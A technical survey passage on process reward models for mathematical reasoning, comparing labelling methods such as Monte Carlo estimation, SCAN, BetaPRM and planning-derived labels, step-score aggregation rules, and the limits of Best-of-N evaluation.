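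The result may not hold if the model that completes the solutions often repairs errors. Suppose it reaches the right answer 90% of the time from a correct step and 30% of the time from a wrong one. With eight completions per step, the any-success rule would accept 94% of the wrong steps. Requiring at least five successes would accept only 6% of them and reject 0.5% of the correct steps.

### What agreement may select for

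Consensus filtering also changes which solutions the PRM learns from. The Qwen team's experiments don't measure this, so the following points are inferences from related results.

Filtering labels by whether Monte Carlo estimation and the judge agree may favour easier problems. *SCAN* compared Monte Carlo labels from four completing models with the human labels in ProcessBench. It also measured how often the completing model solved each problem from scratch, which it calls self-confidence. Labels that matched the human ones came mainly from problems with high self-confidence, while labels that placed the error too early came mainly from problems with low self-confidence, where the model tends to fail even from correct steps. The judge is also weaker on hard problems, with an F1 of 76.2 on GSM8K and 52.2 on Omni-MATH. If both methods are more often right on easy problems, they should agree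 more often on those problems.

Filtering with the judge may also favour error-free solutions. On MATH, the judge correctly identifies 93% of error-free solutions but locates the error in only 46% of flawed ones. If a dataset had 500 of each and its Monte Carlo labels were perfect, filtering would keep about 466 error-free solutions and 232 flawed ones.

Finally, checking for agreement can't catch mistakes that both methods make. A completing model may repair a subtle error that the judge misses, so both methods label the solution correct. This seems most likely when a flawed solution reaches the right answer, especially if the completing model and the judge belong to the same family, as they did here. The released PRM still did well on hard problems, with an F1 of 66.3 on Omni-MATH, well above the judge's.

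### Repairing Monte Carlo labels

*SCAN* deliberately selects easier problems and needs no judge. Its completing model has only 1.5 billion parameters and writes 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH training problems. The share of solutions with the right answer is the self-confidence for that problem. If self-confidence is high, solutions with right answers enter the training set without completions, and every step is labelled correct. Solutions with wrong answers get completions from each step, but only if self-confidence is high enough. This cuts the compute used for sampling to about 6% of the usual amount.

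The method then adjusts the labels in two ways. The completing model often repairs a wrong step before it finally fails, so the true error tends to lie slightly before the first step with no successes. SCAN therefore gives soft labels to the two steps before that point and hard labels to earlier ones. It also divides each soft label by self-confidence, with a maximum of 1:

$$\hat y = \min\left(\frac{c}{SC},\,1\right)$$

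Here c is the success rate from the step and SC is the self-confidence. If a strong model succeeds 60% of the time from a step and 80% from scratch, and a weak model 30% and 40%, the step's label is 0.75 for both. This allows labels from several models to be mixed.

With 101,000 samples, the resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels. Adding samples from two larger models raised the F1 to 59.1. The headline improvement, from 19.9 to 59.1, overstates what the repairs contribute, because the baseline is a model that had no PRM training and was only prompted to find errors.

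The better SCAN model also has a weakness on hard problems that the average doesn't show. It accepted only 48% of error-free OlympiadBench solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels accepted 87%. SCAN never checks the steps of solutions with right answers, so any flawed steps in them are labelled correct in the training data, though the SCAN paper found such flaws to be uncommon where self-confidence is high.

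*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* targets completions that correct an earlier error. A 7-billion-parameter judge model checks whether a later step in each successful completion explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If one does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. This task is narrower than finding an error unaided, but the judge can't detect corrections that aren't stated explicitly.

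The researchers compared their labels with human labels from the PRM800K test set. Ordinary hard labels made with seven different completing models agreed with the human labels only 61% to 67% of the time, far below the 86% Wang and colleagues found on grade-school problems. Removing completions that repaired the step raised agreement to between 67% and 69%, leaving most of the disagreement.

To deal with the rest, they train a PRM on the corrected labels and use it to score the same steps. Where its score differs from the label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. The permitted difference shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. This assumes that a large disagreement is more likely to be a labelling error than a mistake by the PRM. That is a strong assumption when about 30% of the labels are still wrong by the human standard, and the procedure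 could reinforce the PRM's own mistakes.

With 128,000 solutions, F1 on ProcessBench nevertheless rose from 30.4 with ordinary labels to 44.3 after the correction and 57.4 after the repeated training. In one test solution, the policy model treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on ordinary labels gave that step a score of 0.89, and the final PRM gave it 0.36. But the training problems include some from MATH-500, which is normally a test set, so part of the improvement on MATH problems may come from overlap with the tests.

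### Predicting how reliable a score is

Another option is to keep the noisy labels and train the PRM to report how far to trust each score. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, do this with a model called BetaPRM. For each step it predicts a mean μ, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is higher when the model is more certain. Together these define a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is

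$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With a mean of μ = 0.7, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.20, and 50 gives 0.06. Ordinary training with soft labels treats 11 successes out of 16 as an exact target of 0.69. BetaPRM instead maximises the probability of that count under the predicted distribution, so the model can fit an unusual count by widening the distribution rather than shifting its mean. An added penalty discourages high concentration when the mean is far from the observed success rate.

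On problems with images, BetaPRM beat a standard PRM by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the base model, when each chose among 16 solutions. BetaPRM marked down solutions with many uncertain steps. It detected wrong steps about as well as the standard PRM. This is unsurprising, since both learn from the same success counts, and the concentration describes uncertainty about a step's value rather than its correctness. A wrong step that the completing model nearly always repairs can get a high score with high concentration.

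It may be most useful in practice for deciding when to stop sampling. Li and colleagues generate solutions in batches and stop once a cautious estimate for the best solution exceeds an optimistic estimate for every other. Otherwise, they resume from a doubtful step in a competing solution. This method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions and was slightly more accurate.

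BetaPRM doesn't allow for a difference between the model that wrote the completions and the policy model that the PRM will later score. If the completing model was stronger, the PRM will overestimate the policy model's chances. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, try to correct for this as well as for the PRM's own errors. Their BayesianPRM has several scoring heads on one language model. A small network, trained on data held back from the heads, predicts which heads to trust for a given step. The method then shifts weight toward the heads with lower scores:

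$$w_m \propto a_m\,e^{-r_m/\beta}$$

Here $a_m$ is the trust in head m, $r_m$ is its score, and β sets the strength of the shift. If two equally trusted heads give 0.9 and 0.5, their average is 0.70. With β = 0.5, the weights become 0.31 and 0.69, and the final score drops to 0.62. The shift is larger when the heads disagree more and zero when they all agree, even if their scores are all too high.

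On four sets of problems with images, BayesianPRM's scores were closer to the policy model's actual success rates than a standard PRM's. The average Brier score, the mean squared error between the two, was 0.173 for BayesianPRM, 0.209 for the standard PRM and 0.225 for BetaPRM. In Best-of-16, BayesianPRM averaged 56.5%, BetaPRM 55.7%, the standard PRM 55.0% and majority voting 54.3%. These tests compare scores with success rates and final answers, so they don't show whether BayesianPRM is better at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

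### Labels that are correct by construction

Label noise largely disappears if a program can work out the right label. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use planning problems, such as rearranging stacked blocks or delivering parcels, in which formal rules define every legal action. A planning program finds the shortest solution from each state, and their method labels each action by comparing it with that solution:

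| Action | Label |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Has to be undone later | 0.5 |
| Valid but not on any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| On a shortest solution | 1 |

Templates then turn the actions into English sentences. This produced almost a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems, without sampling from language models. The labels measure efficiency as well as correctness, since a legal step that takes a detour gets a label below 1.

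Adding these steps to the Math-Shepherd data raised F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.0, even though the planning problems contain no ordinary mathematics. Adding them to PRM800K raised it from 60.6 to 62.9. For the Qwen team's released PRM, F1 rose only from 73.5 to 73.6. The added steps therefore helped much more when the original labels were poor than when they had already been filtered. The released PRM did improve on problems in other subjects, such as physics, medicine and logic, where its average F1 rose from 28.2 to 31.8.

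Much of the improvement on Math-Shepherd came from flagging errors more often. On Omni-MATH, the PRM located 14% of errors, up from 4%, but accepted 80% of error-free solutions, down from 97%. The planning data may have helped by supplying many clear negative examples as well as accurate labels.

Pisano and Navigli also trained a PRM on PRM800K to predict the original three grades (positive, neutral and negative) as numbers. It scored 60.6, while the Qwen team's version, which treats neutral steps as positive, scored 56.5. Graded labels can therefore be useful when the grades describe the step itself. The soft labels that did badly after consensus filtering instead described the completing model's chance of reaching the correct answer.

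FoVer's labels come from formal verification, which has the same advantage as planning problems. But the solution has to be in a formal language, so a label is useful for ordinary written solutions only if the translation between the two is faithful.

### Learning step scores from final answers

A PRM can also be trained without step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) treats a solution as correct only if every step is. Its PRM predicts the probability that each partial solution contains an error, and a formula combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution. Training adjusts the step scores to bring that prediction closer to the actual outcome, which is whether the final answer was right.

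The obvious formula is the maximum, since one error is enough to spoil a solution. When they tried it, the PRM quickly turned into an outcome reward model (ORM), with a meaningful score at the last step and almost the same value at all the others. The last step's score depends on the entire solution, so the PRM could predict the outcome from that alone. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favours high error probabilities:

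$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Suppose the error probabilities at three steps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The combined value is 0.76 with α = 0.2, close to the maximum of 0.8, and 0.45 with α = 1, closer to the ordinary average of 0.33. Every step keeps some weight, so the earlier ones still affect the PRM.

Jia and colleagues trained a PRM on the Math-Shepherd solutions but discarded the step labels. It reached an average F1 of 40.2, against 27.8 for a PRM trained with the Monte Carlo labels. Their method doesn't require sampling completions, yet its score matches what the Qwen team got from Monte Carlo labels on their own, larger dataset. In the same comparison, a PRM trained with SCAN's method scored 29.1, about half of what SCAN's own researchers reported for a model of similar size, so SCAN's success seems to depend heavily on the data and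 set-up. Jia and colleagues chose α using the MATH part of ProcessBench, which gives their method a small advantage on that part.

When a flawed solution reaches the right answer, this PRM learns to treat the wrong step as correct. The researchers also reduced the human step labels in PRM800K to one label per solution, which recorded whether any step was wrong. A PRM trained on these labels with α = 0.2 almost matched one trained on the individual step labels. This suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from relying on final answers, not from having only one label per solution.

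### Label imbalance and false acceptance

A PRM trained on accurate labels can still accept too many wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. The figures differ because one wrong step makes a whole solution incorrect. If the first error is in step 4 and labelling stops there, the solution contributes three correct steps and one wrong one.

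Cross-entropy training carries this imbalance into the scores. If a PRM can't distinguish between the steps in a group, it gives them all the same score, and the average loss is lowest when that score equals the share of steps that are correct. For a group with the same mix of labels as PRM800K, that score is 0.731, so every step passes a cut-off of 0.5, including the 26.9% that are wrong. A step scores below 0.5 only if the evidence that it is wrong outweighs the initial odds of 2.7 to 1 that it is correct. In the dataset of problems with images where only 3.57% of labels were negative, those odds are 27 to 1.

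The estimate of 0.731 is accurate for such a group, so the loss isn't at fault. Developers could partly fix the problem by raising the cut-off, but that can't help the PRM distinguish steps that it scores the same.

The bias toward acceptance is common but not universal. On PRMBench, another test of step errors, the Qwen team's released PRM accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. GenPRM, which writes out its reasoning, accepted only 52% of correct steps and 26% of wrong ones. The Qwen PRM was not trained on PRM800K, so that dataset's imbalance can't directly explain its bias.

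Agrawal and colleagues consider false acceptance the more harmful error because it limits how accurate Best-of-N can become. Their training method, PRISM, takes an existing PRM and trains it further on pairs of steps, one correct and one wrong, that follow the same partial solution. The loss for a pair is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(r_{\text{correct}}-r_{\text{wrong}})}\right)$$

The pairwise loss falls as the correct step's score rises above the wrong step's. Each pair has one correct step and one wrong step, so the overall imbalance between correct and wrong steps no longer matters.

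PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. Using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps brought the total to about 220,000. In the fraction problem, "the numerator is 14" would count as a wrong continuation of the opening line, because the solution hasn't yet derived it. These examples are hard because the statement is relevant and often true. They also teach the PRM to penalise correct claims that come too early, so it might mark down a solution that legitimately skips steps.

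PRISM trains on easier pairs before harder ones, measuring difficulty by the gap between the two steps' scores. It discards pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher as too difficult to learn from reliably, even though they are the clearest examples of the error PRISM is meant to correct.

| Training on top of the Qwen PRM | False acceptance | False rejection | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
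| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 examples | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Ordinary loss with added examples, 132,000 | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| PRISM (pairwise loss, added examples, easy pairs first) | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The pairwise loss alone cut false acceptance by 8 percentage points. The added examples helped little with an ordinary loss, so most of the improvement required both together. False rejection tripled, but PRISM also made the PRM better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. The average of the PRM's accuracy on correct steps and on wrong steps rose from 63% to 70%, and the trade-off between false acceptance and false rejection improved across a range of cut-offs.

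PRMBench may overstate PRISM's performance because it is built from PRM800K, the source of PRISM's training pairs. For this reason, Pisano and Navigli excluded all PRMs they had trained on PRM800K from their PRMBench results.

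## Combining step scores into one score for a solution

The aggregation rule, which turns step scores into one score per solution, can change which solution wins. For a solution with T steps scored $r_1$ to $r_T$, the four usual rules are

$$\text{product}=\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t,\qquad \text{minimum}=\min_t r_t,\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,\qquad \text{last}=r_T$$

Suppose the policy model writes three solutions to the fraction problem, and all reach the right answer, 14. Solution A takes three terse steps, and Solution B makes the same argument in eight small ones. Solution C expands the bracket wrongly in its third step, but a later mistake cancels the error. The PRM gives the third step an intermediate score and scores the later mistake as correct. The step scores are invented, and the best score under each rule is in bold.

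| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85, 0.80, 0.85 | **0.58** | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.88 for each of eight steps | 0.36 | **0.88** | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.50, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.50 | **0.89** | **0.99** |

A wins under the product, B under the minimum, and C, the only flawed solution, under both the mean and the last score.

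B loses to A under the product, even though each of its steps scores higher than any of A's, because multiplying penalises length. Steps scored 0.95 give 0.77 over five steps and 0.46 over fifteen, so a fifteen-step solution at 0.95 per step only ties with a five-step solution at 0.86. Some penalty is reasonable, since a longer argument has more places to go wrong. But a PRM rarely gives a sound step a score of exactly 1, and the small shortfalls compound even when no step is in real doubt. The penalty also depends on where the policy model puts its line breaks.

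Taking the minimum also penalises longer solutions, though less severely. If a PRM wrongly scores 3% of correct steps below 0.5, a correct five-step solution has a 14% chance of containing such a step, and a correct fifteen-step solution has a 37% chance. The mean doesn't penalise length, but it dilutes errors. A single 0.50 among nineteen scores of 0.99 still leaves a mean of 0.97. A policy model can also raise the mean by adding easy steps.

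### Which rule fits which kind of score

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. The lowest score is an upper limit on this probability.

If the scores are values, the product and the minimum make less sense. Take a correct solution to a hard problem, with values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 after its four steps. The product is 0.12 and the minimum is 0.3, so both rules give the solution a low score because of its early values, even though its final value is 1. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team argue that values shouldn't be multiplied because they depend on one another, and that the last value already reflects the whole solution.

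Some PRMs fit neither description. Jia and colleagues train a PRM to predict whether the solution so far contains an error. The last score therefore covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts an early error again at every later step, but they still use the product. ImplicitPRM scores a step by the logarithm of a ratio between two language models' probabilities. Training fits the sum of these scores to the outcome, so the sum is the natural way to combine them. A product would be meaningless because log ratios can be negative. For example, two bad steps scored −2 and −3 would have a product of +6.

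Scores from a PRM trained on hard Monte Carlo labels are also awkward to combine. The PRM's target is the chance that at least one of several completions succeeds, which is often close to 1 for both correct and repairable steps. If its developers dropped every step after the first error, as the Qwen team did, the PRM was not trained on the later steps of flawed solutions, so its last score on such a solution is an extrapolation.

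Taking the product or minimum of the step scores gives a solution a low score even if it corrects its own mistake. If a PRM rightly gives the wrongly expanded bracket 0.05 and the policy model later fixes it, the solution's minimum score is still 0.05. Jia and colleagues suggest removing retracted steps and scoring only the argument that remains. They did not test this, and it would need a reliable way to identify the retracted steps.

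### Testing the case for the last score

In their main text, Zhang and colleagues report that the last score works significantly better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and that the reverse holds for PRMs trained on labels from humans or a judge. Their appendix gives results for eleven PRMs, each used to choose among eight solutions to every problem in seven test sets. The table shows average accuracy with solutions from policy models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, with the best rule in bold.

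| PRM | Source of labels | 7B: last | 7B: product | 7B: minimum | 72B: last | 72B: product | 72B: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** | 68.0 | **68.1** | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 | 66.6 | **69.4** | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 | 67.5 | **69.3** | 67.8 |
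| Qwen 7B on Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | **69.5** | 69.4 |
| Skywork-1.5B | Not stated | **65.0** | 64.2 | 64.5 | 67.7 | **68.8** | 68.3 |
| Skywork-7B | Not stated | **65.6** | 64.8 | 64.6 | 67.7 | **69.2** | 68.4 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Final answers (ImplicitPRM) | 58.8 | 61.6 | **62.5** | 67.9 | 67.7 | **69.5** |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Final answers (ImplicitPRM) | 58.9 | 62.0 | **63.0** | 68.0 | 67.7 | **69.6** |
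| Qwen 7B on PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** | 68.6 | **69.4** | 69.2 |
| Released Qwen PRM, 7B | Monte Carlo and judge | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 | 69.5 | **69.9** | 69.7 |
| Released Qwen PRM, 72B | Monte Carlo and judge | 68.5 | **69.3** | 69.2 | **70.7** | **70.7** | 70.6 |

Four of these PRMs were trained only on Monte Carlo labels. Taking the last step's score as the solution's score was the best rule for one of the four with the 7B policy model and for none of them with the 72B model. With the 72B model, it was not the sole best rule for any of the eleven PRMs.

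Much of this comes from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions on which the last score does badly. When RLHFlow-Mistral-8B chose among the 72B model's solutions, it got 67.1% of these questions right using the last score and 83.4% using the product. One possible reason is that the Math-Shepherd problems aren't multiple-choice, so PRMs trained on such data get no examples of a final step that names an option. If we leave out MMLU STEM and average the other six sets, the last score becomes the best rule for three of the four Monte Carlo PRMs with the 7B policy model, by 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0 points. With the 72B model, it has a clear lead for only one. On a separate group of Chinese tests, the last score was the worst of the three rules for all four PRMs with the 7B model.

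The other half of the claim is better supported. For the PRM trained on human labels and the two released PRMs, using only the last step's score was the worst rule in five of six comparisons.

*SCAN* also tests both rules on two PRMs trained from the same base model, using only Monte Carlo labels. For the PRM with the smaller training set, the last score gave 69.3% and the minimum gave 69.1%. For the other PRM, the last score gave 68.9% and the minimum gave 70.1%. So the argument for using the last score with values is sound, but knowing that a PRM was trained on Monte Carlo labels isn't enough to predict which rule will work best.

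### When the lowest score falls on the final step

When step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, the lowest score has the most influence on whether a solution is selected. The Qwen team found that for four open PRMs (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-7B and both EurusPRM models), the lowest score fell on the final step in over 40% of the 7B policy model's solutions. The share was much lower for the team's released PRMs. The final step usually states the answer, so the four open models may in practice be scoring answers, as an ORM does.

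The team blames the practice of optimising PRMs for Best-of-N. That is plausible, but they didn't compare PRMs developed with and without such optimisation, and there are other ways to get the same pattern:

- **Monte Carlo labels.** At the final step there is nothing left to complete, so the label depends only on whether the answer is right. Completions may have repaired every earlier error, in which case the final step is the first one labelled wrong.
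- **The training objective.** A PRM can turn into an ORM during training, as happened when Jia and colleagues combined error probabilities by taking the maximum.
- **Scores that cover the whole solution so far.** One problem in ProcessBench asks for distinct integers whose product is 84, and the solution wrongly uses 2 twice in its third step. The finished PRM from Jia and colleagues gave the four steps error probabilities of 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94. It located the error correctly, yet its most pessimistic score was on the final step.
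- **Errors in the final step, and short solutions.** Sometimes the final step really is the wrong one. And in a four-step solution, the lowest score would fall there a quarter of the time by chance.

A developer can check for the pattern as follows:

1. Score several solutions to each of a few hundred problems, and record which step has the lowest score.
2. Compare the share that falls on the final step with the average of 1/T, which is the share expected if the position were random. For three solutions with 4, 5 and 10 steps, that average is 18%.
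3. Separate solutions with right and wrong answers, then repeat the check on solutions where people have marked the first error. The worrying cases are those with an early error where the PRM gives every step a high score until the last.
4. Plot the average score by position in the solution next to the actual share of correct steps. A PRM that has turned into an ORM will show a flat line and a sudden drop.
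5. Remove the final step's score and choose again. If the PRM reads from left to right, the other scores don't change, so this needs no further computing. If accuracy falls to that of a random choice, the earlier scores weren't helping.

The appendix results allow the opposite test, keeping only the final score. For Skywork-7B with the 7B policy model, the final score alone gave 65.6%, against 64.6% for the minimum, which fits the suspicion that Skywork-7B works like an ORM. For EurusPRM-Stage1, keeping only the final score cut accuracy from 62.5% to 58.8%, so its earlier scores help to pick solutions, even though its lowest score often comes last. This result doesn't show that the earlier scores locate errors well.

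### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

Choosing the rule that gives the best result on the test solutions inflates a PRM's reported accuracy, because part of the gain is luck and won't carry over to new problems. This is easy to do, since trying another rule takes seconds once the PRM has scored the solutions. In the Qwen team's appendix, picking the best of the three rules for each PRM, instead of using the product for all of them, would raise accuracy with the 7B policy model by 0.5 points on average and by as much as 1.1.

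Which PRM scores higher can also depend on the rule. With the 7B policy model and the product of the step scores, the Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels beats their PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels by 64.9% to 64.3%. With the same policy model and the last step's score, it loses by 64.7% to 65.4%. Of the two PRMs in *SCAN*, the one trained on more data leads by 1.0 point with the lowest step score but trails by 0.4 points with the last.

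Sometimes the choice of rule changes only the margin. The released 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM beats every other PRM of 8 billion parameters or fewer in the appendix under all three rules, again with the 7B policy model. It leads by 2.7 points under the product, 1.5 under the minimum and 0.5 under the last score. The team's main comparison used the product, which gives the largest lead. This was a reasonable choice because the product was already standard, but readers who see only the main comparison would overestimate how secure the lead is.

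Recent papers differ in which rule they use for which PRM. *SCAN* applied the minimum to every PRM in its main comparison and rescored them all on the same solutions. Jia and colleagues used the product for three methods (their own, Math-Shepherd and SCAN) and the minimum for three others, depending on whether the PRM outputs probabilities or unrestricted numbers. This choice is principled, but SCAN's developers and the Math-Shepherd team had both used the minimum for their own PRMs. Averaged over three policy models, Jia and colleagues' PRM reached 55.2% and SCAN's 54.2%, both under the product. That one-point lead is smaller than the 1.2-point difference that changing the rule made to the score of one of SCAN's PRMs in the *SCAN* paper's tests. Their PRM's lead over PQM, which reached 52.0% under the minimum, could be due to the rule as well as the model.

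Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) are more transparent in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*. Their model, BiPRM, reads each solution forwards and backwards and combines the two scores for each step. They tested it in 54 combinations of test set, policy model, base model and training objective, and published results for four rules in every one. The mean averaged 47.45%, the minimum 47.34%, the product 47.01% and the maximum, which takes the highest step score, 45.88%. Although the mean did slightly better, they kept the minimum as their standard rule, arguing that a single error invalidates a proof. The full results also show that the maximum, the worst rule on average, was the best of the four with the smallest base model and solutions from one of the policy models.

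The simplest safeguard is to choose the rule before testing, based on what the scores are supposed to mean. If that doesn't settle the choice, developers can pick the rule that works best on a separate set of problems and keep it for the test, following the same procedure for every PRM they compare. The separate problems should resemble the test problems, and the solutions should come from the same policy model, because the best rule can depend on the policy model. For Skywork-7B, using the last score was the best of the three rules with the 7B policy model and the worst with the 72B model. Either way, developers should publish the results under all the rules, which takes little extra work because the step scores already exist.

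## Judging a process reward model by the answers it selects

Once an aggregation rule has turned step scores into one score per solution, a developer can test a PRM by Best-of-N without anyone reading a step. Cobbe and colleagues tested their verifier this way in 2021, and most later groups did the same. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), for example, uses Best-of-8 to measure how much a PRM helps solve problems.

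The test takes little work because the problem sets already come with answers. Tests of step scores were much scarcer. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions in PRM800K that could test whether a model finds the first error, which is why they built ProcessBench.

### What the test measures

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems for which the solution a PRM selects has the right final answer, measured with one policy model, one N and one set of problems. If all N solutions to a problem have the right answer, or none do, every PRM gets the same result on it, so PRMs can differ only on problems where some solutions are right and others are wrong.

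In easy problem sets, few problems have both correct and incorrect sampled answers. In the main test by Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team, majority voting solved 96.7% of GSM8K problems and pass@8 was 98.1%, so a perfect selector could beat majority voting by only 1.4 percentage points. On OlympiadBench, the possible gain was 15.2 points.

Because the test ignores the steps, an ORM can do about as well on it as a PRM. Zhang and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter ORM that reached 68.9% on Best-of-8, while their PRM of the same size reached 69.3%. With 64 solutions per problem, the ORM was slightly ahead, by 60.5% to 59.2%. But the PRM was far better at checking steps, with an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench compared with the ORM's 38.9. A developer who saw only the Best-of-N results would have little reason to expect that difference.

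### When every right answer rests on a mistake

Best-of-N can also penalise a PRM for checking steps well. Suppose a policy model writes eight solutions to the fraction problem, whose right answer is 14. Five expand the bracket wrongly and end in 7. The other three make the same mistake, then a second one that cancels it, and end in 14. Two models score them, with invented scores:

| Solutions | Number | Strict step checker | Answer recogniser |
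|---|---|---|---|
| One error, ending in 7 | 5 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Two errors that cancel, ending in 14 | 3 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.90 |

The step checker rejects all eight solutions, but best-of-8 still selects the one with the highest score, whose final answer is 7. The answer recogniser doesn't check the algebra. It picks a solution whose final answer is 14 because 14/35 equals 2/5. Best-of-8 therefore marks the step checker wrong and the answer recogniser right, although only the step checker found the mistakes. Even if the step checker gave all eight solutions the same score and chose at random, it would pick a right answer only three times in eight.

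A strict checker is at this disadvantage only when every solution with a right answer is flawed, because otherwise it can choose a sound one and pass the test. How much the disadvantage matters depends on how often right answers come from flawed solutions.

### How common these solutions are

Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions from twelve open models. Zhang and colleagues later had people check right-answer solutions from a single policy model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the published version of their paper gives the shares. Both found that flawed solutions become more common as the problems get harder:

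| Problem set | Right-answer solutions in ProcessBench | Share flawed in ProcessBench | Share flawed for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% | 27.4% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% | 43.4% |

The experts could not agree on about 30% of the solutions they read. The ProcessBench figures leave these out, so the true shares could be somewhat higher or lower.

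If flaws were independent across solutions, the probability that all k solutions with right answers are flawed would be $f^k$, where f is the share of right-answer solutions that are flawed, as given in the table. On Omni-MATH, this probability is 52% when only one of the N solutions has the right answer, 27% when two do, and 14% when three do. On GSM8K, it is about 0.1% when two do. In practice, flaws cluster, because a policy model that has no valid method for a problem tends to repeat the same shortcut. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 questions that a 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning.

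They also gave these 32 questions to stronger models. Flawed reasoning led to 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These shares, from 14% to 48%, are high partly because the researchers had selected questions that tend to produce flawed solutions. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 58 of 117 right answers to olympiad-level problems that were not selected in this way.

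The most recent figures are from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. That rate is uncertain because the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 labels.

We can't tell from these studies whether the problem is shrinking, because they use different questions and standards. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. Yeadon and colleagues don't count an omitted proof as an error, but they do count any false statement, however minor.

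Mang and colleagues also studied how a model can reach the right answer without a valid argument. They had their 4-billion-parameter model answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set, and for 83% of the problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right result without a derivation. This fits the idea that the model sometimes remembers an answer and writes a solution around it, though the researchers note that the link is only a correlation.

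### How well PRMs catch them

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that have a right answer but a flawed step. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM located the first error in these solutions. Their average gives each of the four problem sets equal weight, although only 7 of the 521 solutions come from GSM8K, so one GSM8K solution moves the average by 3.6 points. The pooled column below counts every solution equally.

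| PRM | Errors located, average of four sets | Errors located, pooled | Error-free OlympiadBench solutions accepted | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B on Math-Shepherd data | 3.8% | 4% | 94% | 64.3% |
| RLHFlow-Deepseek-8B | 9.7% | 12% | 51% | 64.9% |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | 11.4% | 10% | 43% | 64.2% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.9% | 14% | 71% | 64.2% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 23.5% | 21% | 20% | 61.6% |
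| Skywork-1.5B | 26.4% | 18% | 26% | 64.2% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.4% | 21% | 18% | 62.0% |
| Skywork-7B | 27.8% | 17% | 32% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 7B on PRM800K | 38.2% | 33% | 87% | 64.9% |
| Released Qwen PRM, 7B | 53.9% | 56% | 86% | 67.6% |
| Released Qwen PRM, 72B | 58.1% | 66% | 82% | 69.3% |

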